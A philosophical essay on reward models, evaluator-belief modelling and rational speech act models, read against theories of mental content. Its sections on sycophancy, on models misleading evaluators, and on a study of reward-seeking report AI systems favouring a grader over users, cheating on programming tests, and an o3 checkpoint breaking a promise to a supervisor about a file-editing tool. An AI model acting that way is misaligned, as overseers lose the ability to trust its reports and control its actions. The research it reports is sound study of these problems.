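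An obvious objection to both accounts is that a creature could want things without being able to learn from getting them. Someone who lost all capacity for reward-based learning but still went to the kitchen when hungry would seem to want food, as the dispositional theory implies. Reinforcement accounts do better with Quinn's example of a man who switches on radios, at least if switching them on reinforces nothing, because they imply that he has no desire to do it.

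Which of these theories is right affects what we can learn about desire from IRL. If the dispositional theory is right, a person's policy is the right kind of evidence, even if it fits several interpretations. Better evidence would come from how each outcome changes what the person does next if Dretske or Schroeder is right. Suppose the shopper takes anchovies for a month, has one bad meal, and buys tuna from then on. A reinforcement theorist would focus on the week of the switch. Ramachandran and Amir assume that a person's policy stays the same, so their method would treat the change as noise.

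## Reward models trained on comparisons, and the information a judgment carries

It is hard to tell from people's daily behaviour how they would like a chatbot to answer a question, so engineers who train language models ask for their judgments. A rater reads two answers to the same question and clicks on the one she prefers. The click is an action, but engineers collect it because it should indicate something about the rater, as a thermometer reading indicates the temperature. Some philosophers call this relation carrying information and have built theories of content on it. Applying those theories to raters is a philosophical reconstruction of what the engineers are doing.

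### From clicks to scores

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard model of such choices in 1952, long before anyone applied it to language models. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, each answer has a hidden strength p, and a rater picks A over B with probability p<sub>A</sub>/(p<sub>A</sub> + p<sub>B</sub>). If we write each strength as the exponential of a score r, this becomes

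$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ turns equal scores into a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 into 0.73 and a lead of 2 into 0.88. This is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β set to 1.

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score r, at the end of an answer. For each comparison, the training program computes the loss −log σ(r<sub>chosen</sub> − r<sub>rejected</sub>) and adjusts the model to reduce it. The loss is 0.69 if the two answers have equal scores. It falls to 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by 1, and rises to 1.31 if the rejected answer leads by 1.

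A rater's choice between two answers shows which one they prefer but not how strongly. The gap between the answers' scores depends on how consistently raters choose, so an answer that wins 88 comparisons out of 100 gets a bigger lead than one that wins 73. The gap reflects strength of preference only if raters are less consistent when they care less about the difference. For its Llama 2 models, Meta tried using the strength of each preference by requiring a bigger gap in scores where raters saw a bigger difference. It dropped the idea for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk.

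The reward model then replaces the rater. The language model being trained writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Engineers still use this method, but language models now do much of the judging. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model that judged its own answers to open-ended questions, with several votes to make the judgments more reliable. Many teams now give the judge a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to answer research questions using search tools, the judge awards 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains a smaller judge to reproduce the median of the scores that several leading models gave. When a program can check the result, for example by running tests on code, engineers often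 don't use a judge.

Some rewards combine several signals. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which also trains models to write research reports, uses

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}}+0.2\,R_{\text{format}}+0.2\,R_{\text{cite}}+0.1\,R_{\text{search}}$$

If each part ranges from 0 to 1, perfect formatting makes up for a loss of 0.4 on the rubric. People's preferences influence systems like these earlier, when somebody decides how to produce the rubrics and what weights to use.

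### What a signal means

Informational theories explain what a mental state is about in terms of the information it carries. Ryder surveys several of them, which differ mainly in how they account for error.

Fred Dretske proposed a strict version in 1981, on which a signal carries the information that something is so only if, given the signal, the probability that it is so is 1. But a thermometer with a small hole leaks alcohol, so its column might stand at the 10°C mark when the air is at 12°C. A column at that mark therefore indicates only that either the air is at 10°C and the tube is intact, or the tube has a hole and the air is warmer. This is the disjunction problem, which also made Joan's thought mean "a cat or a small fox". Dretske's early answer was to hold certain channel conditions fixed, such as an intact tube, and ask what the signal guarantees under those conditions.

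In 1977, Dennis Stampe proposed a causal theory of representation, in which a state represents whatever would cause it under fidelity conditions. These are roughly the conditions in which the system that produces the state is working well and nothing interferes.

Jerry Fodor tried to avoid specifying good conditions. A carrot can make someone think there is a pencil in front of them, because carrots sometimes look like pencils. Carrots would not cause such thoughts if pencils didn't, but pencils would still cause them even if carrots looked completely different. Fodor calls this asymmetric dependence, and holds that a thought is about the cause on which its other causes depend.

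These theories were designed for perceptions and beliefs, and are hard to apply to desires because tuna doesn't usually cause the desire for tuna. But a rater's preference does cause her click. We can therefore treat the click as the signal, the preference as its source, and the reward model's score as a summary of many clicks. We can then use the theories to explain what a click indicates about a preference, but this doesn't yet explain what the preference itself is about.

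### "Better", or "better or longer"

Suppose raters respond to quality plus half of any extra length. If answer A is better than answer B by q and longer by ℓ, its lead is

$$r_A-r_B = q+\tfrac{1}{2}\ell$$

If two answers are equally good and one is two units longer, the longer one scores 1 higher and raters choose it 73 per cent of the time. A well-trained reward model will reproduce that difference and correctly predict raters' choices. But the difference would also be 1 if one answer were better by 1 and the same length, or better by 2 and two units shorter. So it is unclear whether a higher score means "better" or "better or longer".

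On Dretske's strict definition, a lead of 1 carries only the information that q + ½ℓ equals 1, which favours the disjunctive reading. A single click carries less, because the Bradley-Terry formula gives the weaker answer some chance of winning no matter how far behind it is. Channel conditions can make the information more specific. If we hold length equal, a lead of 1 guarantees that A is better by 1, but if we hold quality equal, it guarantees that A is two units longer. Nothing in the statistics favours the first condition over the second. We choose the first because we already think the judgment is about quality.

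Some later theorists relax Dretske's requirement. On one version, a signal means whatever it correlates with most strongly. This makes the meaning of a score depend on which answers the engineers happened to collect. Suppose that differences in quality and length are independent, and that each has a standard deviation of 1. The lead then has a correlation of 0.89 with quality and 0.45 with length. If the differences in length are four times as large, the two correlations swap places. The score would now mean "longer", although nothing about the raters has changed. (The sum q + ½ℓ correlates perfectly with the lead in both cases, so the theory also needs a reason to exclude it.)

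On Stampe's theory, what the score means depends on whether length interferes with raters' judgments. If tired raters skim the answers and mistake length for thoroughness, it may be interfering, and then the score means "better". If they simply like longer answers, nothing is interfering. To tell these cases apart, we need to know how raters judge when their judgment is working well, and theories like Stampe's generally have trouble specifying such fidelity conditions without circularity.

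Fodor's theory does better here because it suggests an experiment. If raters use length as a sign of quality, their tendency to choose longer answers depends on their tendency to choose better ones. Once they notice that the extra text is repetition, they should stop favouring length but still favour quality. The score would then mean "better", and the earlier votes for padding would be mistakes. If they knowingly keep choosing the padded answer, neither tendency depends on the other, and we have no grounds for calling those votes mistakes.

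However, Fodor offers only a sufficient condition for content. Ryder points out that a blow to the head might make someone think of pencils, whether or not pencils themselves do, and that Fodor can reply only that his theory does not apply to such a case. Similarly, if some raters tend to click on whichever answer comes first, they could keep doing so even if they stopped caring about quality. Fodor's theory may then not apply to actual raters either.

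We could say that a reward model's score is about quality, because engineers make reward models to measure quality. In the same way, a leaky thermometer still represents temperature because someone made it for that purpose. We could equally say that the score is about what raters would click on, because training favours whatever predicts clicks. Neither interpretation explains what the raters' own judgments are about.

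### The answer on the screen and the facts behind it

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by judging videos of its attempts. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it was grasping it and approved. They may have been approving of the grasp or of the image, and both are part of the causal chain that normally leads to approval. This is the distality problem that Ryder illustrates with a fuel gauge. When a rater judges an answer about a medicine, a similar chain runs from the facts about the medicine to the answer that describes them, then to her impression that the answer is accurate, and finally to her click.

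Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* compares several explanations of how a perception can be about a distant object rather than the retina. Under Karen Neander's rule, a perception is about the more distant of two candidates if the nearer one carries information about it but not the other way round. When someone rates an answer about a medicine, an accurate answer carries information about the medicine, but the facts about the medicine don't determine which answer appears on the screen. The rule therefore implies that the rating is about those facts, provided the text is a reliable guide to them. Lang and Forré cite evidence that language models can mislead evaluators who are short of time or expertise into overrating their work. In those cases, the text doesn't carry the information the rule requires.

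Peter Schulte imagines insects that turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that need potassium and have evolved to snap only at red insects. Neander's rule allows the toad's perception to be about potassium, but Schulte thinks it should be about redness, the more immediate property. Raters are often in the toad's position, since they can see an answer's citations and confident tone but not whether it is true. On a view like Schulte's, their ratings would be about the tone. The analogy is imperfect because Schulte's theory covers only perception, and judging an answer also takes inference.

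Dretske's later solution, which Garson defends, has more practical value. It relies on several routes to the same thing, as Petersen discussed with the frog, and takes the content to be whatever those routes have in common. A rater who only reads an answer has one route to the facts, while one who also runs the code, opens the cited sources and asks a specialist has several. The common element is whether the answer is right. Giving raters more ways to check an answer should therefore make their ratings more accurate, and on Dretske's theory it may also change what the ratings are about.

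### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Lang and Forré deal with the same chain by modelling the evaluator's beliefs. If she approves when the hand is only near the ball, and we know that she believes it is holding the ball, her approval is evidence that she values grasping. In their model, an AI system's behaviour has various features, and she assigns a value R(ω) to each feature ω. The actual strength of the feature is λ(ω), and the strength she believes it has is ε(ω). The true value G of the behaviour and the feedback G<sub>O</sub> that she gives are then

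$$G=\sum_{\omega}\lambda(\omega)R(\omega),\qquad G_O=\sum_{\omega}\varepsilon(\omega)R(\omega)$$

The feedback is useful because the same values R appear in both sums. Lang and Forré first assume that the evaluator reports G<sub>O</sub> exactly and that the engineer knows the features, their actual strengths and the evaluator's beliefs about them, which leaves only R unknown.

In one of their examples, a child called Alice scores four stories:

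| Features of the story | Alice's score |
|---|---|
| 1 unit of rule-breaking, 1 of moral lessons | −3 |
| 1 unit of non-linear storytelling, 1 of moral lessons | 1 |
| 1 unit of scariness, 1 of moral lessons | 0 |
| 3 units of non-linear storytelling, 2 of moral lessons | 4 |

Only one set of values fits these scores: −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. The engineer can now predict how much she would like any other story with known amounts of these features.

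With less helpful evidence, several sets of values may fit. Lang and Forré call the resulting uncertainty about G the ambiguity, and show that it equals

$$\text{Amb}=\Lambda(\ker\mathcal{E}\cap\mathcal{V})$$

Here 𝒱 is the set of values the engineer considers possible, ker ℰ contains the changes to those values that would not affect the feedback, and Λ converts those changes into differences in G. The ambiguity disappears if the actual features of everything the AI system might do are weighted sums of the features the evaluator believes she has observed. If the engineer has no prior information about her values, this condition is also necessary. Prior information can replace some of the evidence. For example, if the engineer knows that a child's liking for scary stories always equals her dislike of moral lessons, he doesn't need Alice's score for the third story.

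In another of their examples, an evaluator checks code and doesn't notice that one program has a security vulnerability. She never believes that she is looking at a vulnerability, so an engineer can't learn from her feedback how much she dislikes them, and a reward function that favours vulnerabilities fits the feedback perfectly. If she also sees a program whose vulnerability she does notice, the ambiguity disappears even though she still misjudges the first program, provided the engineer knows how she misjudges it.

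This approach also clarifies the problem of length, though Lang and Forré don't discuss it. Suppose one rater cares only about quality but believes that each extra unit of length adds half a unit of quality. Another judges quality and length accurately, and values a unit of length half as much as a unit of quality. Both score an answer of quality q and length ℓ as q + ½ℓ, so no one could ever tell them apart from comparisons alone. Someone who also knew their beliefs could infer that the first rater values only quality, while the second values length as well.

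But beliefs have content too, and Lang and Forré take that content as given. They note that a trivial belief model with a single feature, goodness, can always represent an evaluator's values and feedback. To specify that model, however, an engineer would already have to know how good everything is. A naturalistic theory faces a similar worry about circularity when it specifies the evaluator's beliefs.

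Lang and Forré don't expect anyone to know an evaluator's beliefs exactly. They prove that an engineer can instead use a model that covers the true one, meaning it can represent every pairing of true values and feedback that the true model can. If the covering model leaves no ambiguity, the feedback is enough to recover G. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large language model, hoping that human concepts are roughly weighted sums of those features. This proposal has not yet been tested.

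### Raters who differ

A reward model usually learns from many people, and the data often don't show who they were or what they were looking for. Suppose 60 out of 100 raters pick A over B. Perhaps everyone slightly prefers A and sometimes picks B, or perhaps 60 people strongly prefer A and 40 strongly prefer B. In both cases, the reward model gives A a reward 0.41 higher than B's.

With three answers, the scores can even reverse a majority preference. Suppose 60 raters rank the answers A, B, C, the other 40 rank them B, C, A, and everyone chooses accordingly. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 100 to 0. If raters compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. The reward model therefore predicts that B beats A 58 per cent of the time, but the actual figure is 40 per cent.

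Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call unrecorded differences like these "hidden context". They show that when it is present, standard preference learning implicitly follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how well they do on average against the others. They recommend estimating a distribution of scores for each answer, so that disagreement shows up as a wider spread.

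Lambert notes that a single rater's preferences may also shift as she works through many examples, although the model treats her choices as independent. Informational theories have a further problem, because the score doesn't come from a single preference. B's lead of 0.31 over A reflects the mix of raters and the formula that combined their choices, not any individual's preference or the majority's view.

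### What reward models track

Real reward models have a bias similar to the invented length bonus in the earlier example. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), researchers have found scores that correlate with length independently of quality ever since they first applied RLHF to language models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also studies the effects of paragraph breaks, words repeated from the question, exclamation marks and bold type. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measures whether reward models favour text that resembles the output of particular language models. This resemblance explained an average of about 1 per cent of the variation in how they ranked answers, and between 4 and 16 per cent for individual models.

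Bias towards agreement is more worrying than bias towards exclamation marks. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses questions that contain a user's misconception. For each question, the researchers sampled 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. For a substantial share of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Training on those scores would make a language model more likely to confirm the error.

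Replacing human raters with a model that follows written principles does not necessarily remove the bias toward sycophancy. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma model judged answers by the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The researchers then fitted a reward model with a separate coefficient for each of several readable qualities. The coefficient for sycophancy was positive, although the constitution explicitly discourages it. The separate coefficients made this bias visible, and penalising it made the trained model's ratings of people's work depend less on the opinions users had expressed.

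Removing one bias can also strengthen others. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that when engineers correct for length, training may favor other features that correlate with quality more strongly than before, especially sycophancy and expressed confidence. If so, holding length fixed doesn't isolate quality, contrary to the channel condition in the example. The score would still mean something like "better, or more agreeable, or more confident".

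### What trained systems track

The distality problem arises again for the goals of the system itself when it is trained on such scores. One system may have learned to do what its developers want, and another to do whatever its grader rewards. They behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that can tell the two apart. The full paper is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

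Højmark and colleagues change a model's beliefs about its grader by training it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals. In early trials, each set of documents described only one party's preferences, so the results were ambiguous. If a model learns that its grader likes a certain Python construction and starts using it more, it may be trying to get a better grade. But it may also have inferred that users like the construction, and be trying to please them. The researchers found this kind of inference in some models' written reasoning.

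Their solution is to train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers the construction and users prefer the alternative, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the first copy uses the construction more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'. To check the method, they trained versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it was wrong only about the version trained to please users, whose choices slightly favoured the grader's preferences.

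They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader increased during the run, while the results for conflicts between other parties changed much less. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

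| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite, so the late checkpoint usually broke its promise when the leadership wanted honesty and kept it when the leadership wanted the task finished. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

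The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The extra training may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. On the early checkpoint, for example, both sets of documents made broken promises less common, perhaps because both mention honesty so often. That effect alone could not explain why the gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 points. The late checkpoint's behavior seems to depend more on the grader's verdict than on the wishes the verdict should convey.

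The experiment resembles the test that Fodor's theory suggested for raters, because it separates two causes that usually occur together. Researchers could try something similar with people by telling half the raters that the longer answers in a batch contain padding, and the other half that those answers are more thorough. If only the second group favoured the longer answers, this would suggest that raters had been treating length as a sign of quality.

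## Intentions inferred from what people say

The shopper can ask an assistant for tuna rather than leave others to guess from his purchases. Requests like this are rich evidence of what people want, but they rarely specify everything. If the shop stocks five kinds of tuna, the assistant has to work out which one he means, perhaps from the fact that he didn't bother to say "in olive oil". Rational speech act (RSA) models, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, treat this kind of interpretation as inferring why a speaker chose her words.

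### A game with three objects

Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, explain the models with one of Frank and Goodman's games. A speaker and a listener both see a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of them in mind and may say only one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle".

The model starts with a literal listener, L<sub>0</sub>, who assumes only that the word is true:

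$$L_0(s\mid u)\;\propto\;P(s)\,T(u,s)$$

Here P(s) is the probability the listener gave object s before hearing the word, and T(u,s) is 1 if the word u is true of s and 0 otherwise. If all three objects were equally likely beforehand, a literal listener who hears "blue" gives the blue square and the blue circle a probability of 0.5 each.

Next comes a speaker, S<sub>1</sub>, who picks words for their effect on that listener:

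$$S_1(u\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L_0(s\mid u)-C(u)]\big)$$

C(u) is the cost of saying the word, such as its length. The speaker's formula is the Boltzmann formula again, with α in place of β. A word is more valuable the more probability the literal listener gives to the right object after hearing it. If C(u) is the same for every word and α is 1, the speaker's probabilities are proportional to the literal listener's. For the blue circle, "circle" would make him certain, while "blue" would make him give the right object a probability of 0.5, so she says "circle" twice as often as "blue".

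| Object she has in mind | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Green square | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

Finally, a pragmatic listener, L<sub>1</sub>, applies Bayes' rule to this speaker:

$$L_1(s\mid u)\;\propto\;P(s)\,S_1(u\mid s)$$

A speaker says "blue" with probability 0.5 if she means the blue square and 0.33 if she means the blue circle. The pragmatic listener therefore gives the square a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.33), or 0.6, and the circle 0.4. Although "blue" is equally true of both, the square is more likely because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle". If α is 2, the speaker chooses her words more carefully, and the probability of the square rises to 0.71.

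The prior still matters. If the circle was three times as likely as the square beforehand, a literal listener who hears "blue" gives the circle a probability of 0.75, and a pragmatic listener gives it 0.67. The choice of word lowers the circle's probability, but the circle remains the better guess. Frank and Goodman measured such priors by telling participants that someone had used a word they didn't know and asking which object the person meant.

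### From objects to preferences

The hidden variable in this game is an object, but the same three steps work if it is a goal or a reward function. Goodman and Frank write in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* that models in which the listener also reasons about the speaker's goals and use of words can account for hyperbole, irony and metaphor.

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, apply the idea to people booking flights. Their speaker has two reasons for choosing her words. She wants the listener to pick the right flight now, and she wants to describe her tastes so that he can choose well later. If θ stands for her preferences, the probability that she says u is

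$$P(u\mid\theta)=\lambda\,P_{\text{action}}(u\mid\theta)+(1-\lambda)\,P_{\text{reward}}(u\mid\theta)$$

where λ is how much she cares about the present choice. (They write α for λ.)

Suppose a traveler can choose between an expensive JetBlue flight and a cheap Delta flight, and she says "I'd like the JetBlue flight." She may like JetBlue, or she may like expensive flights. She would want this flight under either hypothesis, and "JetBlue" and "expensive" identify it equally well, so the action term is 0.5 for both. As a description of her tastes, the sentence fits the first hypothesis much better, so suppose the descriptive term is 0.8 for the first and 0.1 for the second. With λ at 0.5, the two terms have equal weight, and the likelihoods are 0.65 and 0.30. If the hypotheses were equally likely before she spoke, the probability that she likes JetBlue is now 0.68.

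To test the model, Lin and colleagues paired up online workers for a game. One player received a random set of weights on eight features, such as price, airline and number of stops, and described the best of three flights to a partner. In later rounds, with new flights, the partner could guess or ask for another description. The players produced 2,568 utterances in 813 games. The researchers tested their program on the 91 highest-scoring games, so the speakers were unusually good communicators.

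After each utterance, the program estimated the speaker's weights and used the estimates to choose one flight from each of 1,000 new sets of three. It picked the best flight under the true weights 59.1 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 33 per cent. A version that treated utterances only as descriptions of tastes scored 57.8 per cent, and one that used only the flights that utterances referred to scored 52.8 per cent. A program that knew three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the rest would score 60.2 per cent.

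The full model's advantage over the description-only version was small, but it grew as games went on. Speakers tended to keep mentioning the same strong preferences, while each new flight provided evidence about all eight features. The players described tastes the researchers had assigned to them, which may be easier than describing their own.

Lin and colleagues trained their model on thousands of utterances, but a general-purpose language model can do some of the interpreting. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) reuses the flight data and uses a language model to turn remarks such as "american or delta prefered" into a list of the features that matter to the speaker.

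### Instructions as pieces of a plan

People often give instructions while they are doing something, and their actions help to explain what they mean. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a program called CLIPS that infers a person's goal from both her words and her actions. It assumes that she plans for herself and her assistant together, carries out her part with Boltzmann rationality, and sometimes mentions a few important steps of the plan aloud. For each goal she might have, the program works out a plan and lists the commands that could summarise its next steps. A language model then estimates how likely she would be to use the words she did to express each command. The program multiplies this likelihood by the likelihood of her actions and by the goal's prior probability.

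The researchers tested CLIPS on puzzles in which a player must reach one of four gems behind locked doors. In one puzzle, the player asks for a red key but needs two to reach the gem she seems to want. CLIPS brings both, whereas a program that follows the instruction literally brings one. The second test used household tasks such as laying a table. The results table shows the average probability that each version of the program gave to the true goal.

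| Evidence used | Gem puzzles | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and words | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

A hundred people who judged the gem puzzles gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67. CLIPS's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.93, compared with 0.29 for GPT-4V, a multimodal model that newer ones have long since replaced. The researchers wrote the instructions themselves and varied how much the words and actions revealed, so the size of CLIPS's advantage depends partly on their choice of puzzles. The close match with human judgments is better evidence that people also combine what someone says with what she is doing.

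The plan CLIPS attributes to the person includes actions for CLIPS itself, as her assistant. If it has been standing still and treats that as evidence about her plan, it could mistakenly infer that she needs no help. To prevent this, the program treats its own actions as interventions and updates its beliefs only on hers.

### One formula for words, pushes and purchases

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a single formula for learning from many kinds of evidence. They treat each piece of evidence as a choice c from a set of options C. Since a sentence or a push doesn't have a reward of its own, each option stands for one or more courses of action ξ that a robot might take. They call the link between the two a grounding, ψ. The probability of a choice is then

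$$P(c\mid r,C)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c'\in C}\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\big)}$$

where 𝔼 means the average reward over the courses of action that an option stands for.

| Evidence | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two courses of action on display | Itself |
| Demonstration | Every course the person could have shown | Itself |
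| Correction | Every push she could have given the robot | The robot's planned course, bent to fit the push |
| Switching off | Pressing the switch, or leaving it alone | Stopping there, or carrying on as planned |
| Instruction | Everything she might have told the robot to do | All the courses that fit the instruction, equally weighted |

For comparisons, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model with β added. It also covers evidence that nobody meant to give. For example, a robot that finds shoes lined up neatly by a door can infer that somebody probably put them there because they like them that way.

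*Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) gives the example of the instruction "Do not go into the water". A robot could obey by never moving, but a person who wanted that would have told it to stay still. Suppose the robot can stay put, walk around a lake to a house, or wade through the lake to reach it. The person can say "Stay there", "Do not go into the water" or "Go to the house". If she only wants the robot to stay put, staying is worth 1 and the other options 0. If she wants it to arrive dry, walking around is worth 1, staying 0 and wading −1. With β at 2, she says "Do not go into the water" with probability 0.24 in the first case and 0.58 in the second. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, the instruction raises the probability that she wants the robot to arrive dry to 0.70.

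Milli describes this treatment of language as equivalent to RSA. The structure is the same, but the speakers have different aims. In the game with three objects, the speaker tries to give the listener a true belief, whereas here she tries to get the robot to do something good. Lin and colleagues point out that the difference doesn't show in simple games, where a listener who believes the speaker means the blue square will pick the blue square. It matters more in other settings, because a speaker who cares only about the listener's next action may describe her tastes inaccurately to get the action she wants.

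Once all the evidence has the same form, a program can multiply the likelihoods together. In Milli's simulations, demonstrations were most useful at first, when little was known about the rewards, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. The kind of evidence a person chooses to give can also be informative. Someone who reaches for the off switch instead of nudging the robot's arm probably thinks the robot is about to do something terrible.

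### Utterances as effects of intentions

These methods suggest a theory of what utterances indicate, though this is a reconstruction, since their designers don't present it as a theory of content. An intention causes a speaker to choose certain words, and a listener with a causal model of the speaker can infer the intention from the words. This resembles the informational theories of Dretske and Stampe, since the utterance is a signal and the intention is its source. Unlike in those theories, what the signal indicates depends on which other signals the speaker could have sent. For example, "blue" points towards the square only because the speaker could have said "circle" instead.

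The two kinds of model treat error differently. Suppose a speaker means the blue square but says "circle" by mistake. The RSA model above gives this slip a probability of zero, whatever the value of α, because "circle" is false of the square. A listener who uses the model will therefore be certain that she means the circle. Scontras and colleagues note that the truth values can instead be matters of degree, which would allow for slips. In the formula of Jeon and colleagues, every option has some probability of being chosen, so a speaker can want one thing and ask for another.

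The theory explains how words can reveal intentions, but it doesn't explain what gives an intention its content. CLIPS starts with a list of possible goals, one for each gem, and infers which one best explains the words. A naturalistic theory would also have to explain what makes a state of the person a desire for the yellow gem.

The shopper's request for tuna doesn't by itself settle the dispute with the rival interpreter who claimed that the shopper wants an umbrella, because the rival can reply that by "tuna" the shopper means umbrellas. The literal meaning of the word rules this out, but RSA models take literal meanings as given, in the function T(u,s).

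Some philosophers hope to explain literal meaning by how people use words, and the blog post *Exploring the Rational Speech Act framework* connects this hope to RSA. The German sentence "es regnet" means that it is raining because of how German speakers use it, but the connection can't simply be that they say it only when it rains. Lewis held that a grammar is correct for a community if, combined with a general account of how people use language, it correctly describes what its members say, think and expect of one another. An RSA model is a simple version of such an account. On this view, the rival can't reinterpret "tuna" for the shopper alone, since the whole community uses the word for fish.

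This is progress, but the circularity remains, because the description of the community's practice includes its members' beliefs and intentions, which already have content. If we explain their intentions by what they say, and the meaning of what they say by their intentions, we need a further constraint on both.

A similar regress can arise within a single conversation, because what a listener infers depends on how he thinks the speaker expects him to interpret her, and so on. RSA models stop the regress by assuming that the reasoning starts with someone who doesn't think strategically, either a listener who takes every word literally, as in the game above, or a speaker who says anything that is true. The blog post suggests that the speaker may be the more natural starting point, given Lewis's idea that a language rests on a convention of saying certain things only in certain conditions.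 Both versions start from literal meaning, which engineers usually get from a language model trained on large amounts of human writing.

### What else she could have said

An RSA listener also needs to know which words the speaker considered. Suppose she doesn't know the word "circle". She will always say "blue" for the blue circle, but still only half the time for the blue square. When she says "blue", the probability that she means the square is now 0.33. A listener who wrongly thinks she could have said "circle" will still put it at 0.6, so he will conclude that she probably means the square when she probably means the circle. Researchers can fix the list of words in experiments, but Scontras and colleagues report that the field has no settled way of choosing the alternatives for ordinary conversation.

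The same problem arises for actions. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all he notices, although a cheaper, larger packet is on the same shelf. Since he saw only one packet, his choice is no evidence of which he would prefer, and an observer who began with a probability of 0.5 that he prefers the expensive one should keep it. But an observer who assumes that he compared the two, with the preferred packet valued at 1, the other at 0 and β at 2, will be 88 per cent sure that he prefers the expensive one.

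Freedman and colleagues measured the damage in simulations where a robot learns from routes across a grid with patches of lava. The simulated person picks the best route from one set, and the robot assumes that she picked it from another. They then compared how well the robot did with the wrong set and with the right one. The loss, measured in the person's true rewards, depended on how the sets differed:

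| Is the best route open to the person? | The robot's assumed set | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Smaller than hers | 0.04 |
| Yes | Larger than hers | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly overlaps hers | −0.001 |
| No | Larger than hers | 0.228 |
| No | Partly overlaps hers | 2.059 |

Most mistakes about the options did no harm, and the median loss was zero in every row. The high average in the last row comes from a few very large losses. Suppose the person can choose only between two terrible routes and takes the slightly better one. If every other route the robot assumes she could have taken is shorter and crosses less lava, it will infer that she prefers long routes and lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, because a larger set is more likely to include something worse than what she chose.

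Most of these sets were random, but one further simulation used a mistake people might really make. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the square marked as the goal, since "goal" suggests a place to finish. The robot treated reaching the goal as one feature of a route among others. It wrongly inferred that she had considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal, and the loss was 0.666.

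### Speakers who aren't trying to teach

RSA models also assume that speakers are cooperative, an assumption related to the principle of charity. In a guessing game, someone who wants to hide that her object is the blue circle might say "blue" because "circle" would give it away. A trusting listener would then think the square more likely, as she hoped. A speaker can also be truthful without being especially helpful. If she picks at random between the two words that are true of her object, she is equally likely to say "blue" for the square and the circle, so the listener should still give each a probability of 0.5.

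People may vary in how far they think about their listeners. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) studies this in a game where a listener uses a speaker's message to pick the right image. It models both listeners who take messages literally and listeners who reason about how the speaker chose them.

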